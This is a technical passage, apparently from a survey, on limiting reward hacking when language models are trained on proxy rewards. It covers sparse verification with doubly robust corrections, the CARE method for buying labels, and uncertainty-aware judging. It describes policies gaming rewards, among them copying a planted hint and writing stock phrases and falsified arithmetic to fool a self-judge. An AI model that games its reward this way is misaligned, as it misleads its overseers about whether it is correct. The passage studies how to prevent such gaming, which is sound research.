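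An invalid error bound can do lasting harm. Suppose two options have true values of 1 and 0.8. The judge scores the worse option correctly but gives the better one 0.6, an error of 0.4, while the learner assumes the error is at most 0.1. Ignoring random noise, the better option's upper bound can't exceed 0.7, so the learner settles on the worse option. Direct measurements of the true values can't correct this, because the learner always uses the lower of two upper bounds, one based on the judge's scores and the other on the measurements.

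Exploitation does less damage to a control variate, because the expensive source keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose the earlier plan of 21 cheap runs per expensive run was designed for a correlation of 0.9, and exploitation lowers the correlation to 0.3 without changing how much either source varies. If $c$ stays the same, the estimate has about 1.5 times the variance of spending the whole budget on expensive runs. If the correlation flips to −0.9, it has four times the variance, but a new $c$ restores the full benefit. Researchers have since tried a similar correction with language models, in the form of doubly robust rewards.

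Refitting stops working when the policy exploits the learned reward so consistently that nearly every answer gets the same high score, because the matched answers' scores then vary too little to estimate a correlation. MFPG-PPO's checks would probably then set $c$ to zero, and the policy would learn only from the few verified answers, if some of them pass.

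## Verifying one answer in twenty

In the robot experiments, the robot trials set the direction of each update and the simulator only reduced the noise. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) tried the same idea on a language model whose proxy reward favoured an obvious exploit. Checking a random 5 percent of answers was enough to reach about 98 percent accuracy, but only when the checks were incorporated into the reward correctly.

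### A proxy that pays for copying

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters. It solved whole-number expressions with one to three operations, and each prompt added a hint, "A classmate says the answer is", followed by a number. The hint was right 30 percent of the time. A program could check any final answer, but Wang counted each check as a cost. The proxy reward was half learned score and half bonus for agreeing with the hint:

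$$\tilde Y = 0.5\,\hat r + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer} = \text{hint}\}$$

Here $\hat r$ is a small classifier's estimate of whether the answer is correct, based on the untrained model's internal activations. The classifier required 4,096 checked answers from the untrained policy, 3,276 for fitting and 820 for testing. Given one right and one wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 89 percent of the time. Wang added the copying bonus by hand to imitate reward models that favour agreeing with the user.

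Each run trained on 25,600 answers, in 200 steps of 16 prompts with eight answers each. The algorithm, RLOO, compares an answer's reward with the average reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wang tested each of the 39 runs, three per setting, every 25 steps on 512 held-out answers.

With the proxy alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 81.8 percent to 31.8 percent, and the final policy gave the hint as its answer 99.7 percent of the time. In two of the three runs, the best checkpoint was the untrained policy.

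Raising the KL penalty weight from the usual 0.02 to 0.2 kept final accuracy at 79.8 percent. If the bonus is 0.5, a weight of 0.02 lets training multiply the odds of copying by up to $e^{25}$, which is effectively no limit, while a weight of 0.2 limits the factor to about 12. The stronger penalty prevented most of the damage, but the policy ended up no better than it had started.

The proxy was flawed even apart from the copying bonus. The final proxy score averaged 0.959, and the bonus accounts for only about half a point of that. The classifier must therefore have given these answers about 0.92 on average, even though fewer than a third of them were right.

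### Replacing the score

The obvious way to use a check is to replace the proxy score with the verifier's score. Doing this for a random share $p$ of answers gives the same expected reward as weighting the verifier by $p$ and the proxy by $1-p$. In the toy case with an honest and an exploiting answer, the exploiting answer therefore has the higher expected reward until $p$ exceeds 2/7.

Substitution also failed in Wang's runs, where final accuracy was 32.0 percent with 5 percent of answers checked and 44.8 percent with 20 percent checked. Without checks, copying a wrong hint earns about 0.5 more than giving the right answer, assuming the classifier scores both alike. Checking a third of the answers would remove this advantage, but checking 20 percent leaves an advantage of 0.2. At 20 percent, the policy learned to copy more slowly, and a longer run would probably have lowered its accuracy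 further.

### Correcting the score

Wang's alternative keeps the proxy score and adds a correction whenever there is a check. Let $Y$ be the truth, and let $V$ be 1 for a checked answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = \tilde Y + \frac{V}{p}\,(Y - \tilde Y)$$

The average of $V/p$ is 1, so the average reward is $\tilde Y + (Y - \tilde Y) = Y$, whatever the proxy score was. The variance of $V/p$ is $p(1-p)/p^2$, so

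$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,(Y - \tilde Y)^2$$

Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the proxy or the assumed checking rate is right. Here the developer sets the rate, so a bad proxy adds noise but no bias.

When 5 percent of answers are verified, the factor $(1-p)/p$ is 19. The table gives the rewards in the toy case, including those for a verified-only scheme that uses the same formula with the proxy set to zero.

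| Scheme | Answer | Reward if unchecked | Reward if checked | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | honest | 0.6 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Substitution | exploiting | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Corrected | honest | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1 | 3.04 |
| Corrected | exploiting | 1 | −19 | 0 | 19 |
| Verified only | honest | 0 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Verified only | exploiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the corrected reward, an unchecked exploit earns 1 and a checked one earns −19, so the gains cancel on average. If the policy exploits once in a hundred answers, a checked exploit occurs once in 2,000 answers, or about every 16 steps in Wang's set-up. Between checked exploits, training slightly favours the exploit, so each update must be small enough for the effects to average out over many updates.

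The proxy reduces noise only while it is mostly right. In the toy case, the corrected reward is less noisy than the verified-only one until the policy exploits the proxy about 46 percent of the time. Above that rate, the verified-only reward is less noisy. A control variate with an adjustable coefficient, like the one in the robot experiments, would adapt to this change. Wang's recalibrated version does something similar by adjusting the proxy score to match earlier checks on answers with similar scores. It also checks some kinds of answer more often than others.

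| Scheme | Share checked | Final accuracy | Average accuracy over the run | Labels, including the reward model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | 31.8% | 40.6% | 4,096 |
| Substitution | 5% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 5,338 |
| Corrected | 5% | 96.5% | 93.8% | 5,359 |
| Corrected and recalibrated | 5% | 98.1% | 94.9% | 5,384 |
| Verified only | 5% | 97.5% | 90.1% | 1,288 |
| Substitution | 20% | 44.8% | 63.7% | 9,241 |
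| Corrected and recalibrated | 20% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 9,320 |
| Verified only | 20% | 96.9% | 93.6% | 5,060 |
| Verified only | 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 25,600 |

### What the reward model's labels bought

The final accuracies of the corrected and verified-only schemes are too close to rank. Sampling error alone is about 0.7 points for a single run, and the standard deviation across the three runs per setting was as high as 2 points.

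The schemes differed in speed. With 5 percent of answers checked, every run with the recalibrated reward averaged between 94.6 and 95.1 percent over training, while the verified-only runs averaged between 89.4 and 90.6 percent. Before the full experiment, Wang predicted that verified-only training would be slower.

But the reward model's 4,096 labels are more than three times the number of checks in such a run. Including those, the recalibrated scheme used 5,384 labels, close to the 5,060 used by verified-only training at the 20 percent rate. It still learned a little faster, averaging 94.9 percent compared with 93.6 percent.

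Verified-only training at the 5 percent rate needed just 1,288 labels in total and reached 97.5 percent. For a developer who cares only about the final policy, the reward model wasn't worth the labels needed to train it here. It makes more sense if it already exists, many runs can share it, or generating answers takes far more resources than checking them.

The task was also easy, since the untrained policy already got roughly four answers in five right. When the policy rarely succeeds, the correction removes much of the extra benefit a reward model might offer. A near miss with a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0 receives 0 on average, the same as a hopeless answer, so the partial credit that helps a weak policy under a dense reward cancels out. The policy is still trained on the verifier's own objective, with less noise if the proxy is good.

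### Why dividing by the spread breaks the correction

The guarantee is about the average reward, and GRPO doesn't preserve it. Suppose a group has one honest and one exploiting answer, each with a 5 percent chance of being checked. About 90 percent of the time, neither is checked and the exploiting answer gets an advantage of +1. In the other 10 percent, a check on either answer puts the honest one ahead, and the exploiting answer gets −1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks the rare reward of −19 to the same size as the common +1, so the exploit's average advantage is about +0.8.

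In this example, training favours the honest answer only when the checking rate exceeds 29 percent, so the correction has lost nearly all its benefit over substitution. Larger groups don't solve the problem. In a group of eight with four answers of each kind, training at a 5 percent checking rate still favours the exploit on average.

RLOO avoids this because it only subtracts a baseline. Dividing all groups by the same constant would also be safe. Wang's training did cap the size of each gradient, which can weaken large corrections, but the results suggest that the cap did little harm here.

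### Why some verification is necessary

Wang also proves that without any verification, no learner can guarantee good results if it can't rule out a world where the outcomes are reversed. Suppose two worlds have the same prompts and proxy scores, but every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. A policy's success rates in the two worlds then add up to at most 1. If the best policy in each world succeeds at a rate of $V^*$, any policy's shortfalls from that rate add up to at least $2V^* - 1$, so one of them must be at least $V^* - \tfrac12$.

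A learner that never verifies gets the same data in both worlds, so it has the same chance of ending up with any given policy in each. In at least one world, it therefore has at least an even chance of falling short of the best policy by $V^* - \tfrac12$ or more. If the best policy is right 98 percent of the time, a learner that falls this far short is right at most 50 percent of the time.

The copying bonus is a milder case. It is the same whether the hint is right or wrong, so it can't be used to tell Wang's task from one where the classmate is always right.

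Background knowledge, such as the rules of arithmetic, can replace some verification. A single reliable check would also distinguish between two worlds that are exact opposites of each other. The proof therefore explains why there can be no guarantee without checks, but not why checking 5 percent of answers was enough.

A second theorem bounds the loss when the policy stays near its starting point. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the proxy's errors on the starting policy's answers, and let $C$ be the largest allowed chi-squared distance from that policy, a measure that grows quickly when rare answers become common. Training on the proxy then loses at most $2\sigma\sqrt{C}$ compared with the best policy within the limit. In the toy case with 1 percent exploitation, $\sigma$ is 0.14. With $C = 1$, exploitation can rise to 11 percent, and the resulting loss of 0.11 is within the bound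 of 0.28.

The verifier may also make mistakes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a verifier that accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. Training produces the same records whether a given accepted answer is right or wrong, so an alarm based on those records would go off just as often if there were no errors. No adjustment based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right answers, because swapping which accepted answers are right and which are wrong would turn a helpful adjustment into a harmful one.

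Independent audits of some accepted answers provide the missing information. In experiments that included a language model, training with partial audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. Wang's correction has the same limitation, because it makes the average reward equal to the check's result.

### Labels from before training

Wang's setup labels all came from the untrained policy, and such labels can miss an exploit that is still rare. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple model with one good answer and many bad ones that a judge overrates. Their recalibration corrects the judge's score only for answers that someone has labelled.

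Suppose there are 100 bad answers, which together make up 1 percent of the starting policy's output. Even with 7,000 labels on typical outputs, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the judge's remaining errors lead the trained policy to give bad answers at least 11 percent of the time. This result is for the weakest optimization the theorem covers, and stronger optimization makes it worse.

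Their remedy, envelope sampling, collects labels on answers that training might make common. One way to do this is to sample from a policy already optimized against the judge and give extra weight to its less likely answers. In the example, about 1,500 labels are enough to find every bad answer with 95 percent probability. A real reward model generalizes from labelled answers to similar ones, so the gap should be smaller in practice. Still, in their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, reward hacking persisted with labels from the starting model, while envelope samples reduced it.

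Random checks during training don't require anyone to predict the exploit, and they gather evidence against it faster as the policy uses it more often. In a run with 1,280 checks, the checks would cover about 13 exploiting answers if the policy used the exploit 1 percent of the time, and about 640 if it used it half the time.

### Choosing a checkpoint with a few checks

A developer could instead train on the proxy and use the checks afterwards to pick the best checkpoint. Wang tested this on the nine checkpoints saved from each of the 39 runs. The simplest method checked the same number of answers from each checkpoint and compared the checkpoints' accuracy. Another applied the correction formula to all the saved answers. A third also dropped checkpoints that looked clearly worse and used the remaining checks on the leading candidates.

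The table shows how far the chosen checkpoint fell below the best one, in percentage points of accuracy. Checkpoints chosen by proxy score alone fell 12.9 points below the best on average.

| Total checks | Accuracy on checked answers | Corrected estimate | Corrected estimate, dropping weak checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

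The proxy scores more than halved the loss with 64 checks, about seven per checkpoint, but no longer helped with 1,024. At every budget, dropping weak checkpoints did slightly worse than checking them all equally, although Wang had predicted it would do best. Nine checkpoints may be too few for dropping to help.

Selecting among checkpoints can only recover a policy that training has already produced. The best checkpoints in the proxy-only runs averaged 81.8 percent accuracy, so even perfect selection could not have exceeded that average. Training with about 1,300 checks produced policies that were right about 98 percent of the time.

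### Showing the judge one answer in a hundred

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) largely prevented reward hacking by using true answers for only 1 percent of prompts, without a correction formula. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether its own answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes".

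Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, nearly matching a run trained on the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer 12 before doing any calculation, miscalculated the order as $18, and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

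Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Rentschler and Roberts then put the true answer in the judge's prompt for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10 percent of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1 percent.

This is a form of substitution, which failed in Wang's experiment even at 20 percent. The reward here is a log-probability, which probably explains much of the difference. Suppose that, without the true answer, the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 0.90 for an honest solution and 0.99 for a hacked one. The hack gains only 0.095 in log-probability. If the judge is given the true answer and assigns "yes" a one-in-a-million probability for the hacked solution, the reward is −13.8. Honest solutions then earn more on average once the judge is given the answer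 on 0.7 percent of prompts. If the reward were the probability itself, the threshold would be about 8 percent. These probabilities are invented, and a less certain judge would need the true answer more often. If it assigned "yes" a 1 percent probability for the hack when given the answer, the threshold would be about 2 percent.

The large penalty also works only if the algorithm preserves it. Rentschler and Roberts, like Wang, subtracted the group's average reward without dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. With the division, the 99 percent of groups judged without the answer would have had far more influence than the other 1 percent.

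Their proxy was also much better from the start. The judge's verdicts alone had brought accuracy above 90 percent, so hacking probably added only a little reward, whereas Wang's proxy gave half a point for copying. Each true answer was also more useful, because the judge could use it to assess all six solutions to the same problem. With 96 prompts per update, 1 percent is about one such group per update. The policy's input did not show which problems these were, and stock phrases that earn reward on every problem are easy to penalize by checking a few problems.

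Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. This is possible because the judge and the policy share weights. But the training loss applies only to the solution text, not to the verdicts, so the penalty on hacked solutions is a simpler explanation.

It may not be enough on harder problems. If the judge gives an honest solution only a 50 percent chance of being correct, a hack that raises this to 99 percent gains 0.68 in log-probability. If a hack that the judge catches still gets −13.8, the true answer would have to appear on nearly 5 percent of prompts to offset that gain.

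## CARE: choosing which questions to buy labels for

Random spot checks can use many labels on answers that the label-free signal already grades correctly. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to request labels only for the questions where they would change the update most.

Wang and colleagues study a setting with no reward model. The policy samples eight answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes a free pseudo-label, which training treats as correct without a check. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). A limited budget also covers the true answers to some questions, usually 20 percent of those in each training step. CARE, short for Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation, is their method for choosing these questions.

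### Why majority answers stop working

A majority vote can be right more often than a single answer. If a policy gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the majority of eight answers is right about 71 percent of the time, counting half of the ties as right. If the policy gives the right answer only 40 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 71 percent of the time. GRPO then makes the wrong answer more common, so the next vote is more likely to be wrong.

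In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several methods that reward a model's confidence or the agreement among its samples. Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the initial model than on the training settings. These methods strengthen whatever the model already tends to answer, which helps only where its confidence matches its correctness. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained policies on such rewards and counted the different final answers in each batch. The count dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, and the policy eventually gave the same answer throughout a batch and even across batches.

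Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall, and used a masking test to trace it to wrong pseudo-labels. They compared every majority answer with the correct answer and gave zero weight to questions where the two differed, and training stayed stable. In the unmasked runs, the share of correct majority answers shrank steadily before accuracy dropped sharply.

The number of training questions also affects whether training collapses. He et al. found that small training sets avoided collapse even when every initial majority answer was wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the effect of size to coupling between questions, in which an update on one question also changes the answers to others. But training on a small set can still collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter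 model trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. The share of samples giving the most common answer approached 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero.

Ye and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't require buying labels. They still reward popular answers, but they update the policy only on the reasoning, not on the final answer's tokens. The policy then can't raise its reward simply by making a popular number more likely at the end. With this method and some extra votes from pairwise comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3 percent on nine benchmarks. Training with true answers gave 43.9 percent, and the best checkpoint from majority voting gave 41.4. CARE's experiments don't include this method, so we don't know how many of CARE's labels it would make unnecessary.

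### The corrective advantage gap

A wrong pseudo-label distorts the update more in some groups than in others. Wang and colleagues measure the distortion by computing the group's GRPO advantages twice, once from the true answer ($A$) and once from the majority answer ($\tilde A$). The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the two lists:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G} (A_g - \tilde A_g)^2}$$

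The paper's example is a problem about four people playing a two-player game, in which the number of losses must equal the number of wins. The correct answer is 6. Two of the eight samples answered 3 and two answered 4, and the vote returned 3.

| Final answer | Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (pseudo-label) | 2 | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 6 (correct) | 1 | −0.58 | +2.65 |
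| Another answer or none | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The differences are 2.11 for each answer of 3, 3.22 for the answer of 6, and 0.20 for each of the others. The gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 4.41.

For a wrong majority with $m$ votes and $k$ correct answers among the rest, the gap depends only on these two counts and the group size. If $k$ is at least 1, the GRPO formula gives

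$$s = \sqrt{2G\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{mk}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right)}$$

| Votes for the wrong answer, out of 8 | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.66 |

When five of eight answers agree on a wrong answer and the other three are correct, switching from the majority label to the true label reverses the sign of every advantage. When all eight agree on a wrong answer, the gap is zero because neither label produces an update. The gap is also zero when the majority is correct, because the two labels are the same.

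Wang and colleagues prove that a larger gap lowers the maximum possible alignment between the two updates. In the simplest case, where the gradients of the eight answers are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine of the angle between the updates is $1 - s^2/2G$. In the example, this is −0.22, so the vote pushes slightly against the true update. The limit is much looser when some directions dominate the gradients. If the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions is 10, the same gap allows a cosine as high as 0.73.

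Wang and colleagues also tested the gap directly against other selection rules. They used each rule to choose among questions with wrong majority answers, then replaced the chosen questions' pseudo-labels with the correct answers. Choosing the questions with the largest gaps greatly reduced collapse, but choosing at random, by how evenly the votes were split, or by low average token probability did not prevent it.

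### Keep, buy or drop

Computing the gap requires the true answer, so CARE has to predict it. It uses two small neural networks, whose inputs are available almost for free: the policy's internal representations of the question and each answer, the lengths of the answers, the share with a readable result, and the sizes of the voting blocs. At each step, CARE works as follows:

1. The first classifier estimates the probability $c$ that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the questions with the highest estimates and trains on their pseudo-labels.
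2. For every other question, the second classifier assumes that the majority is wrong and predicts how many of the remaining answers are right. Each possible count implies a gap, and CARE averages these gaps by their predicted probabilities.
3. CARE buys the true answers to the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to the budget.
4. It drops the rest from the update.

For the larger models on maths, CARE kept 25 percent of the questions. In a batch of 64, it would keep 16, buy labels for about another 13 and drop the remaining 35. Dropping questions saves labels and some training computation, but not the computation the policy has already used to generate eight answers to each.

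The advantages used in the update are

$$A^{\text{mix}} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if CARE bought the label} \\ c\,\tilde A & \text{if it kept the pseudo-label} \end{cases}$$

A kept question with a reliability of 0.7 therefore has 70 percent of its normal influence. CARE multiplies by $c$ after GRPO divides by the group's spread, so the division can't cancel the weight the way it probably canceled HERO's prompt weights.

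CARE then trains both classifiers on the newly bought labels and a sample of older ones, so that their predictions keep up with the policy. But after a warm-up period, the new labels come only from questions whose majority answer the first classifier classified as unreliable. If it wrongly classifies a certain kind of majority answer as reliable, CARE keeps those questions, buys no labels for them and gets no direct evidence of the mistake.

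The gap is also slightly mismatched to CARE's choice, because it compares the true label with a wrong pseudo-label, while CARE's alternative to buying a label is to drop the question. If no answer in the group is right, training on the true label gives no update, just as dropping the question would, so the label is wasted. If some answers are right and some are wrong, the true advantages have the same overall size however the votes were split. CARE's ranking therefore mainly has to separate groups that contain a right answer from those that don't. It can do this because, in groups of eight with a wrong majority, the gap is above 4 when there is a right answer and at most 2.83 when there isn't.

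### Results with 20 percent of the labels

The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The middle three columns use the same label budget.

| Model and task | Majority answers only | Random purchase | Largest true gaps | CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
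| Qwen3-4B, maths | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini, maths | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic | 3.6 | 6.4 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 26.3 | 29.6 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 9.4 | 10.5 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, logic | 24.4 | 22.9 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 41.3 |

On maths, CARE recovered between 55 and 100 percent of the difference between training on majority answers and training on full labels, while buying labels at random recovered almost none of it. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs, so differences of about a point are uncertain, but the large differences on logic puzzles are convincing.

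CARE even beat the method that knew the true gaps, so its lead doesn't come only from choosing which questions to label. The other methods trained on the majority answer, right or wrong, for every question whose label they didn't buy, whereas CARE dropped most of those questions. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods on bought labels alone, all of them improved on maths, and CARE beat most of them. A version that used the true gaps to reduce the influence of wrong majority answers almost to zero matched training on full labels for most models. Knowing which majority answers to ignore may therefore help nearly as much as knowing the right answers.

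The ablations suggest that choosing which questions to label still helps. Accuracy fell when CARE bought labels at random from the questions it hadn't kept, or when it trained without any pseudo-labels. Predicting the gap directly worked less well than predicting the number of correct answers. On the smallest Qwen model, the first classifier was less accurate, and keeping 10 percent of the questions worked better than keeping more. On maths, that model matched training with full labels once the label budget reached 40 percent.

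Evidence from a loan-credit task also supports filtering. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added 1,000 unlabelled examples to the same 500 labelled ones in each run. The score fell by 3 percent when they used plain majority voting on the new examples. It rose by 14 percent when they filtered the pseudo-labels by comparing the policy's internal representations with those of verified answers.

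Yang and colleagues reverse part of CARE's rule for choosing labels. They rank the questions by uncertainty, drop the least uncertain, which the model can probably already answer, and buy labels for the most uncertain. Their best version used 58 percent of the questions and labels for 29 percent. It scored 49.5 percent on maths, 0.3 points above training on all the questions with full labels. They set the cut-offs by first labelling a few questions from across the ranking. CARE could use a similar sample to test the pseudo-labels it treats as reliable.

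### Sending unfamiliar comparisons to a stronger judge

In training on human preferences, the expensive label may be a verdict from a strong language model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model to grade the comparisons where its uncertainty is low and sends the rest to DeepSeek-R1.

CARE's reward model takes two answers together and estimates the difference in their rewards. With an ordinary reward model, only the differences between scores matter, so two equally good models can give the same answer different scores. The variation in a single answer's score is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. Estimates of the difference in reward between two answers don't have this problem.

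The uncertainty measure depends on how unlike the training data a comparison is. Let $\phi$ be a list of features that the model computes from the new pair, and $\phi_i$ the same features for training pair $i$. Then

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $q_i$ is the model's predicted preference for a training pair and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are constants. Every training pair makes $\Sigma$ smaller in the direction of its own features. A familiar pair therefore has a $u$ close to 1, and an unfamiliar one has a higher $u$. A close call between two familiar answers keeps a low $u$ and stays with the reward model, because a judge can add little where people themselves disagree.

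When $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 labels one answer as better or the pair as a tie. The training code converts a win into a large fixed reward difference and a tie into zero. An answer's advantage is its average reward difference from the other answers to the same prompt.

Xu and colleagues first tested this on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to mislead reward models with differences in style.

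| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Targeted calls gained 2.6 to 2.9 points per thousand, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 for random calls. The judge took longer on the uncertain pairs, so at the 44 percent rate the whole test took 15 percent longer than with random calls.

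The benefit for a trained policy is less certain. With about 18 percent of comparisons sent to the judge, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8 percent with targeted calls and 28.5 percent with random calls, compared with 28.1 percent with no calls. But when a random 6 percent were sent, the win rate was only 26.5 percent. Calls to a better judge are unlikely to have caused a drop that large, so the results probably vary by chance by more than the 1.3 points between targeted and random calls.

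### Scaling down uncertain rewards

Another option is to reduce the influence of uncertain scores without buying a better label. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each score. They treat the width of the range as noise, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and subtract the average noise from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the real variation, $\sigma_s^2$. The advantage becomes

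$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\sigma_s}$$

In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20, and the group's mean is 9. Standard GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 1 for the other three, the bad answer's advantage falls to about +0.40, but the good answer's also falls, to −0.22. The good answer stays below average because the inflated score still counts fully in the mean.

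Pan and colleagues tested only how well the reward model predicts held-out scores, and left policy training to future work. On the half of the UltraFeedback data where the model was most certain, it explained 79 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 56 percent for an ordinary model on random halves.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty by imagining an adversary that can make the reward worse but pays for moving away from the model's beliefs. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the reward to train on is

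$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. In the toy case with an honest and an exploiting answer, suppose the honest answer's 0.6 is certain and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exploiting answer's score of 1 falls below 0.6 only if its standard deviation exceeds 0.28. If several reward models all score the exploit close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.0125 and the exploit still wins.

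### When the cheap signal is confidently wrong

Targeting and scaling both assume that the reward model is uncertain where it is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly assumes that the average error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Singha's method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots. The assumption fails when a reward model is confident in a wrong score.

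The routing results include many scores that were confident but wrong. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 44.9 to 65.3 percent at the highest rate tested. The judge alone reached 78.9 percent. The difference comes from pairs that the reward model scored itself, so on at least 13 percent of the hard pairs, the reward model was confident but wrong and the judge was right.

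Training can make this worse, because the policy moves towards high scores whether or not they are uncertain. If uncertain scores count for less, the policy gains most from exploits that the reward model scores with confidence. The problem is worst with majority voting, because the vote becomes unanimous as the policy collapses. A rule that buys labels where the vote is split would then buy none. Any labels bought at that point would also come too late, since a group of eight identical wrong answers gives no GRPO update even when the true answer is known.

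### Keeping targeted checks unbiased

Random checks find confident errors at the same rate as any others, and the correction formula in the spot-check experiment relies on knowing that rate. Targeted checks can also keep the reward right on average if every answer has some chance of being checked, and the developer records that chance, $p_i$, and divides each correction by it. This doesn't work for CARE, which buys labels only for the top-ranked questions. The others have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that.

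Suppose a developer can check 5 percent of answers and flags the most uncertain tenth. Checking 32 percent of the flagged answers and 2 percent of the rest uses the same budget as checking 5 percent of everything. Each answer contributes noise equal to its squared error times $(1-p_i)/p_i$, where $p_i$ is its probability of being checked. This multiplier is about 2 for the flagged answers, 49 for the others and 19 under uniform checking. Targeting reduces the total noise only if the flagged tenth contains more than 64 percent of the total squared error. If the reward model confidently scores an exploit, more of the error falls outside that tenth, and uniform checking may be better.

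CARE's setting suits this correction unusually well. A bought answer grades the whole group, so a developer could correct the advantages after GRPO has normalized them:

$$A' = \tilde A + \frac{V}{p}\,(A - \tilde A)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the developer bought the label and 0 otherwise. The average of $A'$ is the true advantage $A$, so dividing by the spread no longer breaks the guarantee. The noise is $(1-p)/p$ times the squared gap, and for a fixed number of labels it is smallest when each question's chance of selection is proportional to its gap. CARE's predicted gaps could therefore set these chances instead of a fixed cut-off, with a minimum chance for questions whose majority answers look reliable. In the example with the correct answer of 6 and a 20 percent chance of buying the label, the correct sample would get an advantage of +15.5 when the developer buys the label and −0.58 otherwise.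 As with random spot checks, training would need small steps.

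## Weak and strong judges in rubric-graded training

CARE depends on obtaining true answers, which are unavailable for many tasks. A developer who trains a model on medical questions, for example, often has only a weighted rubric and a language model that judges answers against it. The expensive signal is then a stronger judge, and two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether it is worth the money.

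### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong judge

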